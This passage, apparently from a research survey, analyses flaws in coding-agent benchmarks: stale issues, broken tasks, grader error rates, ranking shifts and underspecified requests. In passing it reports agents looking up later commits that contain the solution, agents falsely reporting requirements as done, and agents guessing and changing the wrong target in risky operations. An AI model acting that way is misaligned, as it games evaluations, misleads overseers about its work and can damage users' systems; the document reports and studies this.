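Of the 740 reference patches, 279 fell short at least once, but only six of those couldn't be scored, for reasons that included missing packages, missing data and a processor instruction that not every machine supports. Most of the others ran but didn't make the program reliably faster by the benchmark's standard. In SWE-Perf, the median change in running time was only 0.03%, so tiny variations in timing could decide the result. The problem with those tasks was a weak target rather than outdated code. Ordinary coding benchmarks should have less of this trouble because they check whether the program gives the right answer instead of how fast it runs.

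### When the issue itself is out of date

The specification can be stale even if the repository isn't. Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, compared the issue text with the merged change for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They found a mismatch in 68 tasks (13.6%), and some tasks had more than one kind:

| Mismatch | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The merged change was incomplete or introduced a bug | 30 |
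| The change did more than the issue asked for | 22 |
| Later discussion added to the issue or revised it | 18 |
| The change followed up an earlier fix | 3 |
| The tests required exact wording that the issue didn't give | 1 |

Six of the 18 tasks in the third row involved a new or revised problem. In the other 12, the person who reported the issue had added missing details. An agent that follows a requirement the developers later replaced has the wrong goal, and it can't see the discussion that would correct it. By the criterion, such an outdated requirement is a fault in the task unless the code shows what the developers decided. This seems to affect about 1% of the benchmark.

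The faulty merged changes are a different problem, because the reference solution may be wrong. In one SymPy task, the developers' fix caused random test failures and had to be fixed again later, but the benchmark still treats the first version as correct.

Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, 14 (41.2%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Some of those 14 may also be hard for ordinary reasons, so this doesn't prove that the mismatches caused the failures.

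The 13.6% is lower than the 16.4% minimum from OpenAI's audit, probably because Wang and colleagues compared the issue with the developers' change, while OpenAI also looked for tests that reject other valid solutions.

### Building on earlier mistakes

An agent that inherits faulty code faces much the same problem as one that inherits outdated code, even if the faulty code is recent. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested ten agents on 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request started a new conversation with the code left from the previous one, and nobody told the agent whether its earlier work had passed. On average, the agents finished only 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing.

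Inherited mistakes hurt agents more than working on agent-written code did. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point. After a single unnoticed mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 points. Part of that rise came from harder requests, since mistakes tend to come just before difficult work. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when agents started from the developers' correct code, so the inherited mistakes also contributed to the rise.

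Agents rarely repaired the damage by themselves. At the next request, they fixed between 8% and 30% of the newly failing tests, depending on the model. After a single message that verification had failed, with no details of what was wrong, they fixed between 28% and 60%. So in many cases the agent could find the mistake once it knew there was one.

This is a fair test of whether agents can work unattended, because the agents made the mistakes themselves. It would be less fair to give an agent someone else's faulty code without the earlier requests, then grade the agent as if the code were correct, because it might have no way of knowing what the code was supposed to do.

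### Evidence from private code

There is little evidence about stale code in private repositories. The experiments described here used open-source projects or small programs that researchers built for them.

The best available figure comes from *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 441 private repositories at 27 companies. Developers had committed 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools once and never changed them. That suggests many such files will become outdated, but an unchanged file isn't necessarily wrong, and some were only months old. The study didn't test whether the files misled agents or lowered benchmark scores.

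Makers of private benchmarks could test whether outdated material causes failures by copying Mehtiyev and colleagues' design. They would correct one stale comment, document or function, rerun the agents several times and count how many results changed. They could publish that count without revealing any code. A clear rise in the pass rate would mean the stale item had been causing failures. To decide whether those failures were fair, someone who doesn't know the answer would still have to search the original repository and check whether the task could still be read in more than one way afterwards.

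## How far can flawed tasks shift a failure rate or a ranking?

An agent's score combines its results on the sound tasks with its results on the broken ones. If b is the share of tasks that are broken, s is the agent's success rate on the sound tasks and q is its success rate on the broken ones, the resolution rate is

observed rate = (1 − b)s + bq

If nobody can pass the broken tasks, q is 0 and only the first part remains.

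### Real-SWE with some tasks left out

The best agent on Real-SWE passed 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). If two of the ten tasks were impossible to pass as specified, they would account for 16 of the 49 failures, and the agent's pass rate on the other eight tasks would be 48.4% (31 of 64 attempts). There is no public evidence that any Real-SWE task is impossible.

| Impossible tasks (hypothetical) | Attempts at the other tasks | Success rate on the other tasks |
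| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 38.8% |
| 1 | 72 | 43.1% |
| 2 | 64 | 48.4% |
| 4 | 48 | 64.6% |
| 6 | 32 | 96.9% |

Every row fits the published score equally well, so a reader can't work out both b and s from that single number. But there must be fewer than seven impossible tasks, because seven would leave only 24 attempts, too few for 31 passes.

A human baseline would narrow the range. Suppose engineers who had never seen the solutions passed 90% of their attempts at the same ten tasks. At most one task could then be impossible, and the agent's success rate on the sound tasks would be between 38.8% and 43.1%. If the engineers passed only 60%, up to four tasks could be impossible and the agent's rate could be as high as 64.6%. Results for each task would help more than the overall pass rate, because if even one engineer passes a task without guessing, the task is possible.

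### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

A grader can also be right about some attempts at a task and wrong about others. Let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong solutions that the grader passes, and r the false rejection rate, the share of correct solutions that it fails. If t is the true share of correct solutions, then

observed rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

and solving for t gives

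true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Datacurve, the data company that built DeepSWE, audited the grader of SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the grader accepted wrong solutions at a rate of 8.5%, rejected correct ones at a rate of 24%, and was wrong on roughly one-third of the trials Datacurve reviewed.

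The 8.5% and 24% are probably both shares of all the trials, because they add up to 32.5%, close to the overall error rate of a third. If the grader had instead been wrong about 8.5% of the wrong solutions and 24% of the correct ones, its overall error rate would have to lie between those two figures.

This makes a big difference to the correction. Suppose the grader passed 40% of the trials, a figure made up for this example:

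| What the 8.5% and 24% are shares of | Calculation | True rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong solutions and correct solutions | (40 − 8.5) / (100 − 8.5 − 24) | 46.7% |
| All trials | 40 − 8.5 + 24 | 55.5% |

If the 24% and 8.5% are shares of all trials, the grader rejected 24 of every 55.5 correct solutions, a false rejection rate of 43%. It accepted 8.5 of every 44.5 incorrect solutions, a false acceptance rate of 19%. Putting these two rates into the formula gives the same 55.5% share of correct solutions.

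Neither correction can safely be applied to other scores on the benchmark, because error rates depend on which agents and tasks an audit covered. For example, a grader that requires one particular function name will reject fewer correct patches from a model that has memorized the name. Using the error rates of 8.5% and 24% in the formula turns the best published score of 80.3% into an impossible true rate of 106%.

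The audit may also have counted some correct verdicts as errors. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) explains that the company used human experts and a language model to review the grader's verdicts. Datacurve's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the grader and the judge, which isn't an error rate. If the judge was wrong in a third of the cases where it overruled a rejection, the corrected rate in the example drops from 55.5% to 47.5%.

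Datacurve sells training data and has its own benchmark to promote, so it isn't a neutral auditor. VentureBeat reports that the same audit found error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE, which would move a score by less than a point.

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, independently checked for a more basic fault by running each of the benchmark's 113 reference solutions through its task's grader. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked software that the graders needed. After Kim installed it, four still failed, even when rerun one at a time. Kim couldn't tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or the environment had changed. If no agent could pass those four tasks, they would lower a score by up to 3.5 points, more than the audit's figure suggests. The whole check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, so benchmark makers have little reason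 to skip it.

### Scoring 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated, a perfect agent might be expected to score about 70%. But OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The formula shows how many broken tasks a model must have passed to get there:

| Broken tasks, out of 731 | Share passed if the model passes every sound task | Share passed if it passes 90% of sound tasks |
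| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 (agent-assisted review) | 28% | 55% |
| 249 (human review) | 42% | 62% |

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. But a model that passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests would still score only about 77% by the agent-assisted review's count and 75% by the engineers' count.

The rest of the passes must come from tasks with other faults, where a model can guess or remember the missing detail. A model may also find the original patch in the repository, which would let it pass even the most unfair test. Shi reports that agents sometimes searched a project's history for a later commit containing the solution. Claude Opus 4.6 tried this in 25% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18%, while Gemini models did so in about 1% and GPT models in none. These figures include attempts whether or not they succeeded, and they cover both Datacurve's own trials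 and runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

Some of the tasks that reviewers judged broken may be sound. If several models pass a task without having seen the answer, the reviewers may have missed something in the code that shows what the task requires.

The 70% is therefore not a strict ceiling, because that would require every attempt at a broken task to fail. A model that scores 60%, well below the supposed limit, may still have lost points to broken tasks.

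### Scores that are too high

Weak tests can raise scores a lot. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, aimed at code that the original tests never ran. GPT-5 then wrote incorrect patches that passed the existing tests, and more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed, which lowered the 30 leading agents' scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points and the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

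New tests can be unfair too. The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 where the new tests required details of the reference solution, and rewrote those tests. Leaving out the new tests for these 53 tasks reduces the average drop to 11.2 points, so most of the drop doesn't depend on the rewritten tests. The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

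Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. The average drop was 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers picked these tasks from those that at least one agent had passed, so the drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller.

The size of the correction depends on how thoroughly researchers look for mistakes. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, found inadequate tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks, and the top score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%. Many of the errors it found came from the program that reads the test logs, not from the tests. For example, if a log entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment for a test's name. Fixing the program exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified that had been counted as successes.

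A failure rate also depends on what counts as correct. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the model's changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

This sounds like strong evidence against the tests, but 11 of the 15 changes had failed them anyway. Among the four that passed, METR found these problems:

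| Problem | Changes affected, out of 4 |
| --- | --- |
| The main function didn't work correctly | 1 |
| The agent hadn't written adequate tests | 4 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 |

Only one of the four changes is a false acceptance. The other three worked but needed tidying. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the changes mergeable, while the original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch.

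Four changes are also too few to show that passing patches are never mergeable. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still include none one time in 16. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would merge roughly half, after adjusting for how often they rejected human work. The August review had no human changes for comparison, so it can't show how strict its reviewers were.

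Newer models do better by this stricter standard, but they still struggle with hard tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, in which open-source maintainers decide what would stop them from merging a change. When Cognition released the benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

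One FrontierCode task asks for a function that prints warnings, to replace the existing warning code throughout a program. For long warnings, Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The user would see the right text, but the patch fails because a later change to the function wouldn't affect those other lines. A maintainer would consider this rejection fair, even though it counts as false if the only standard is what the program does. So a grader's error rates mean little unless we know which standard they refer to.

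### CORE-Bench's rise from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench, the benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12", tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95%, and repairs to the benchmark account for 17 of those 53 points. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, reports that switching from their own harness, CORE-Agent, to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and that repairing the benchmark then raised it to 95%.

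The makers regraded eight tasks by hand and marked Opus 4.5's answers correct. They removed a ninth because its data was no longer online. Some of the eight tasks were underspecified, and others had a statistical fault. To allow for small variations between runs, the makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range that those results predicted. But when all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding error.

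These mistakes were hard to notice when the makers built the benchmark, because the best agent scored only about 20%. A grader can wrongly reject only correct answers, so an agent that gets few tasks right loses few points. Suppose a grader rejects 18% of correct answers, roughly what the rise from 78% to 95% implies. An agent that gets 20% of the tasks right loses less than four points, while one that gets 95% right loses 17. The same effect may explain why repairing *RoadmapBench* helped Claude Opus 4.6 much more than Kimi-K2.5.

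The post describes regrading only Opus 4.5's answers. Other models may have lost points to the same faults, so comparing their old scores with the 95% would be unfair.

### When the ranking changes

A flaw that lowers every score doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If every agent fails every broken task, all the scores shrink by the same factor, 1 − b, where b is the share of tasks that are broken. If two of Real-SWE's tasks were impossible, removing them would raise Claude Fable 5.1 from 38.8% to 48.4% and GPT-6 Astra from 33.8% to 42.2%. Fable would still be ahead, by 6 points instead of 5. The ranking can change only if the flaws affect some agents more than others.

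Yu and colleagues changed the ranking on SWE-bench Verified by strengthening its tests. The top five agents had been within 2.4 points of one another, but the new tests lowered their scores by 12.0 to 16.6 points. The leader dropped to fifth and the second-placed agent moved up to first. All 30 agents changed rank, and the rank correlation between the old and new tables was 0.82, where 1 means the order is identical.

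Counting how many agents changed rank can exaggerate the effect. When Yu and colleagues applied the older *UTBoost* tests to the same 30 agents, 24 changed rank, although scores fell by only 0.7 points on average and the rank correlation was 0.98. The agents' scores were so close that losing credit for a few patches was enough to change their ranks.

For *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve fixed the benchmark's outdated dependencies, removed unreliable tests and graded each patch in a fresh environment. Ten configurations ran on both versions, and their scores changed by −3.8 to +9.1 points. GPT-5.5's best configuration stayed ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's. Lower in the ranking, Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% and overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since scores also vary between runs on the same version.

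Changing the harness can matter more than repairing the tasks. The CORE-Bench post gives results for four Claude models in two harnesses:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 falls from first place to last. The benchmark's makers aren't sure why, but suggest that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work well in Claude Code. Real-SWE's leaderboard also ranks each model together with its harness, as Specific Labs makes clear, so its order could change if every model used the same harness.

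### Eight runs of ten tasks

Specific Labs ran each agent eight times on each of the ten Real-SWE tasks. The repeated runs make the estimate of an agent's performance on those tasks more precise, but they can't show how it would do on other tasks from the same companies.

The value of the extra runs depends on how much the agent's success varies between tasks. Let ρ be 0 if the agent has the same chance of passing every task, and 1 if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. With n tasks and k runs of each, the results are worth about as much as

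nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

attempts at different tasks. For Real-SWE, with n = 10 and k = 8, this is 80 if ρ is 0 but only 10 if ρ is 1. The true value of ρ is probably somewhere in between. The table takes it as 0.5 and shows the rough 95% margin of error for a score of 38.8%:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Equivalent number of different tasks | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | ±23 points |
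| 10 | unlimited | 20 | ±21 points |
| 20 | 4 | 32 | ±17 points |
| 40 | 2 | 53 | ±13 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | ±11 points |

Rerunning the ten tasks any number of times would reduce the margin of error by only about two points. Spreading the same 80 attempts over 80 tasks would halve the margin, but writing new tasks costs much more than rerunning old ones, especially on licensed code.

METR's August 2025 pass rate of 38%, measured on 18 tasks, had a similarly wide 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. Kim makes a similar criticism of Datacurve, which concluded from single runs of ten tasks that its simple harness did at least as well as the model makers' own.

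Published margins of error can leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Epoch AI notes that the confidence intervals on DeepSWE's leaderboard cover variation between runs. On that basis, Claude Fable 5's score of 70% has a margin of 4 points. If the 113 tasks are treated as a sample of the work that people care about, the margin could be as wide as 8 points.

In a benchmark of ten tasks, one flawed task can also decide the ranking. On Real-SWE, where each model made eight attempts at each task, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in four more of its 80 attempts than GPT-6 Astra. If one task has a hidden rule with two plausible versions, and Fable implemented the right one half the time while Astra always implemented the other, that task would explain the whole lead. Fable's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which came last, is harder to explain this way because it is 18 attempts, which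 must come from at least three tasks.

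## Should the agent, or the benchmark's author, infer what the task leaves out?

Benchmark makers disagree about whether the agent should infer a task's missing information during the attempt or the benchmark's author should infer it beforehand and add it to the specification.

The case for having the agent infer missing details is that real requests are short. For *RealSWE*, a benchmark of rewritten public tasks, Lee and colleagues classified the opening requests from 718 real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the user only stated the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared five public benchmarks and found that some tell the agent the names and inputs of the functions to write, while others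 leave these to the agent. A company that tests agents only with such hints learns little about how they would handle requests without them.

The case for having the benchmark's author fill the gaps is that an agent's grade can otherwise depend on whether it happens to guess an unstated choice. Deng and colleagues added requirements and function names to SWE-Bench Pro for this reason, though they call the version without the requirements "potentially interesting", since real tasks can be underspecified.

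These arguments are about different requirements. Suppose a user writes "this crashes on empty input, fix it". If the program's other functions all return an empty list for empty input, the agent can follow that pattern. If half of them return an empty list and half report an error, reading the code won't show which one the user wants. Under the rule that required behaviour must be stated or reasonably discoverable, the agent should fill the gap when the code shows what to do and isn't stale. Otherwise, the benchmark's author should deal with it.

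### What short requests cost

Lee and colleagues took 381 tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests) from the two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences in each task description by type of information and rewrote them in a casual style. The researchers could then remove one type of information at a time without changing the code or the hidden tests.

All seven models they tested did worse on requests as short as real ones, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Bug fixes fell by 9.1 points and feature requests by 3.7. The order changed a little too, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second. The casual style made no consistent difference, so the missing information must explain most of the drop. Four of the models also attempted versions with less and less information:

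| What the researchers removed | Kind of task | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps to reproduce the bug, environment details and miscellaneous details | Bug fix | −1.8 points |
| The desired behaviour | Bug fix | −8.0 points |
| The motivation | Feature request | −3.4 points |

The 1.8-point drop is small enough to be chance. Removing the motivation clearly hurt only one model's results, but removing the description of the desired behaviour hurt all four. This makes sense, because an agent can reproduce a crash and look up the installed versions itself, but running broken code doesn't show what the code should have done.

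Even so, the four models resolved about 46% of the bug-fix tasks without being told the desired behaviour, compared with 54% when told. They could apparently infer it in most cases, although they may have remembered some answers, since the tasks are public.

The 8-point loss is harder to interpret. In some tasks the agent probably missed evidence in the code. In others, the deleted sentence may have been the only description of what should happen, so its removal left the task underspecified. The requests are realistically short, but the grading is unrealistic because a real user might accept either of two fixes or reply with a correction. Lee and colleagues didn't test the leading models of the time, which might infer more.

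### Finding where an attempt went wrong

A benchmark can also score how well an agent infers missing requirements separately from the code it writes. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) did this for 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects, keeping the users' original requests. For each task, GPT-5.4 used the request, the discussion, the code, the merged change and the tests to write a list of requirements that the request leaves implicit (4.5 on average) and a step-by-step plan. Two of the researchers reviewed every list and plan.

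One task comes from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning data. A user reports that importing a tab-separated file strips spaces from the ends of values, even when trimming is switched off. The list adds that the fix must not change how the program imports comma-separated files. A careful engineer could have inferred this, because the user complained only about tab-separated files.

Zhou and colleagues ran three harnesses with six models each, twice on every task. Hidden tests graded the patches. For each failure, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the record of the agent's actions with the list and the plan, and picked the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases.

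| Result | Share of runs, from the lowest configuration to the highest |
| --- | --- |
| Passed all the tests | 17.8% to 49.7% |
| Failed first on the requirements | 24.5% to 46.0% |
| Failed first on the plan | 5.5% to 17.8% |
| Failed first on the code | 7.4% to 37.4% |

On average, 31.5% of runs passed and 46.7% went wrong on the requirements or the plan. About two-thirds of the failures therefore began before the agent wrote any code.

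This probably overstates the benefit of better inference. When an agent misses a requirement and later makes a coding mistake, the run counts only as a requirement failure, but the coding mistake would make it fail even if somebody had supplied the requirement.

The list of requirements is also open to question. A second AI agent checked that each item had supporting evidence, but that evidence could include the developers' own patch, which the agent under test never sees. Some items may therefore be choices that the developers could have made differently. Agents tended to do worst where this seems most likely. In the Codex harness, for example, they covered only 42% of the points about code structure and naming. To find out how many requirement failures were the agent's fault, a reviewer would have to look for evidence of each item in the old code alone.

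### Guessing when the evidence runs out

A careful engineer who can't find the answer will ask, or at least say what they assumed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do the same. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch (a separate line of changes in a repository) or restarting a service. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action and the target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. In the vaguest wordings, the agent might have to delete "the old one" when several things fit that description. The environment and the correct action are the same in every wording of a task, and a program checks what the agent altered.

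Agents acted in 70.9% of runs when the instruction named the exact target, and still in 59.5% when the target was vaguest. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% with an exact target to 8.6% with the vaguest. Vagueness about the action lowered that share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake could do more damage.

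Depending on the configuration, agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, which is 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract reports the higher range as a share of all runs, but the detailed results don't support that. Most of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may be more careful.

How often an agent asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the agent a tool for it.

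Guessing is less dangerous in a coding benchmark, because somebody can review a patch before merging it. A colleague would often want a reasonable guess with a note about the assumption. But pass-or-fail grading gives zero both to an agent that stops to ask and to one that guesses wrong, so an agent can only gain by guessing. Developers who train agents against such scores may be teaching them to guess when they should stop.

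### Letting the agent ask

An agent can discover more of the missing requirements if somebody can answer its questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and to play a user who had the full issue and could answer questions from it. Requiring agents to ask questions raised their success on the shortened issues by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its score on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

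Agents were worse at telling when they needed to ask. The researchers mixed full and shortened issues and told the agents that they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the shortened issues. When it was told that asking was critical to success, this fell to 18%, and it asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked with any of the instructions. These models are old now, and newer ones may judge this better.

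The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. When Qwen 3 Coder had to ask, it asked roughly six straight away, including some it could have answered by reading the code. A good new employee works like the Sonnet models, since this saves colleagues' time for questions that only they can answer.

A test of this kind depends on the simulated person's reliability, because that person's wrong answers count against the agent. *CoworkerBench* reviews the safeguards in other benchmarks, which include regenerating replies that fail a check and using real people instead of simulated ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real user would be.

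### Requirements spread among colleagues

In a company, several people may each know part of the answer. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and that the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the evaluation tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 completed only seven assignments and GPT-6 Astra only eight.

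Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One problem was that agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off answering. Some also mistakenly reported that they had finished, and 31% of the requirements they reported as done failed their tests.

In the benchmark's control, GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, got the complete requirements at the start. They passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments, which suggests that agents fail for reasons other than being bad at gathering requirements.

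If an assignment had six independent requirements and an agent met each one 63% of the time, it would complete about 6% of assignments. Meeting each one 79% of the time should raise that to about 24%. Surprisingly, the completion rate didn't change, so most assignments probably contain at least one thing that the agents get wrong even when given the "complete" requirements. That part may be very difficult, or the tests may check something the requirements leave out. Engineers could help settle this by attempting a few assignments with the same requirements.

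*Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result for agents that take over a project and must recover the current requirements from earlier conversations. The agents delivered complete work in 4.95% of cases, and in only 8.11% when the researchers gave them the correct requirements. Their code nearly always built and seldom broke existing features, but it passed the tests for the new work just 9% of the time.

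Outside coding, the best agents do much better at this kind of coordination. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes 56 simulated working days in which an agent has to infer its duties and coordinate with 15 colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 completed every duty without doing anything prohibited on 69.6% of the days, though 13 of the 18 models did so on less than 20%. So the low completion rates in SWE-CoWork may be due more to the programming or the tests than to coordinating with colleagues.

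Benchmarks could more directly separate how well an agent understands a task from how well it programs. *SWE-Clar* (2026) has agents build new software for a simulated client, with no fixed limit on questions. Once an agent has finished asking, it answers questions about what the client wants, and a judge grades the answers without considering the code. This seems better than SWE-RPG's method of reading an agent's understanding from a log, because an agent can understand a requirement without writing it down. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) converts 75 fully specified tasks, some from SWE-Bench Pro, into sessions with a simulated user. Since the original instructions still exist, researchers could run the same task both ways and measure how much worse an agent performs when it has to ask for the requirements.

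### How an author fills the gaps

Benchmark authors can instead work out the missing requirements themselves. For SWE-Bench Pro, people wrote up to three pieces of text for each task. Deng and colleagues give an example from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to create a web page for every book. Open Library gets book details from Amazon and another source, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback.

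1. The writers start from the commit message, the issue and the developers' discussion, and turn them into a problem statement. The one for Open Library explains why the current sources aren't enough, and says that the program should return nothing if Google finds several matches for a book.
2. They compare this statement with the hidden tests and the reference solution, and write down the details that the agent would otherwise have to guess. If a test looks for an exact error message, for example, the message goes into the requirements. For Open Library, one requirement is that the program tries Google Books only when two particular settings are both on.
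3. If the solution adds or changes functions or classes that other code can use, they list each one's name and file, and usually its inputs and outputs. This list is the interface. The one for Open Library has four functions and two classes.

Sometimes the writers had very little to start from. One commit message read only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)". (A vCard is a file of contact details.) The finished problem statement covers who the problem affects, how to reproduce it and what should happen. It also requires the program to ignore any properties it doesn't recognise and carry on with the import. That's sensible, but it isn't in the commit message, and another engineer might have chosen to warn the user about the lost data.

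### Giving away too much

Deng and colleagues write that the requirements never include code and don't leak solutions. The Open Library requirements contain no code, but they name several of the files to change, and one specifies which existing function call to replace and with what. The interface also divides the main job into three functions that fetch, convert and store the data. Dividing up a job like this is part of an engineer's work, so an agent that passes with the interface has shown less ability than one that passes without it. Deng and colleagues accept that their scores measure how well agents implement a detailed description, not how well they resolve ambiguity.

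An added specification can also turn one engineer's choices into requirements. The Open Library interface includes a class called `BaseLookupWorker`, which runs lookups in the background. A program could fetch the same book details without this class, but an agent now has to create it, even if it would choose a simpler design. Specifying the class is fairer than testing for it without mentioning it, but it means the benchmark rewards agents for reproducing the original design.

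Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks with the added text and 8.2% without it, and GPT-5 also did much worse without it. The researchers removed all of the added text at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from fairer grading and how much from giving away part of the work.

### A vague request, line by line

An author can limit both dangers by recording where each line of a fuller specification comes from. Suppose the instruction for a task in the billing program is "Let customers download their invoices as a CSV file" (CSV is a plain-text spreadsheet format). The author lists everything the hidden tests check and marks each line *stated* if it's in the request, *evidenced* if the agent could find it, and *open* if it's neither.

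| What the tests check | Where it comes from | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer can download a CSV file of invoices | The request | Stated |
| The file contains only that customer's invoices | Every existing customer page has this limit | Evidenced |
| Amounts are in dollars, although the program stores cents | Both existing downloads convert them | Evidenced |
| The file leaves out draft invoices | The customer's invoice page hides drafts | Evidenced |
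| The newest invoice comes first | One existing download does this and the other does the opposite | Open |
| The file includes cancelled invoices | Only the reference solution | Open |
| The file's name is `invoices.csv` | Only the reference solution | Open |

The benchmark's author should omit requirements from the instruction if the agent can infer them from the available evidence. An agent that lets customers download each other's invoices has made a serious mistake, even if nobody told it not to.

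The author has to decide what to do about each open line. The company probably doesn't care about the order or the file's name, so the author should loosen those tests. Cancelled invoices may matter to a customer's accountant, so the author should add "include cancelled invoices" to the instruction. Adding "remove the status filter in `queries.py`" would be worse, because it tells the agent where and how to make the change.

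The marks depend on what information the agent can access. Suppose a manager wrote in the team's Slack that cancelled invoices belong in the download. If the agent can search those messages, that requirement counts as evidenced, and the author can leave it out of the task description. The same applies if the agent can ask a colleague who knows the answer and will give it.

Since the benchmark's author already knows the solution, a second person who hasn't seen it should write down what they would infer from the request and the code. If they expected the file to leave out cancelled invoices, the request and the code probably don't settle that point, even if the author thinks they do.

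### Measuring both kinds of gap

With the lines marked, a benchmark's maker could measure how much each kind of gap affects the score. Agents would attempt every task with the original request, then with the open lines added, and finally with the evidenced lines added as well. The hidden tests would stay the same throughout. Suppose an agent's scores were as follows:

| What the agent gets | Score | Likely reason for the rise |
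| --- | --- | --- |
| The request | 30% | |
| The request and the open lines | 42% | The agent no longer has to guess |
| The request, the open lines and the evidenced lines | 55% | The agent no longer has to search |

In this invented example, about 12 points of the failure rate come from the tasks and about 13 from the agent's weak inference. Another 45% of attempts failed even with the full specification, because of coding mistakes or other faults in the task. The benchmark's maker would need to run each version several times to be sure of such differences.

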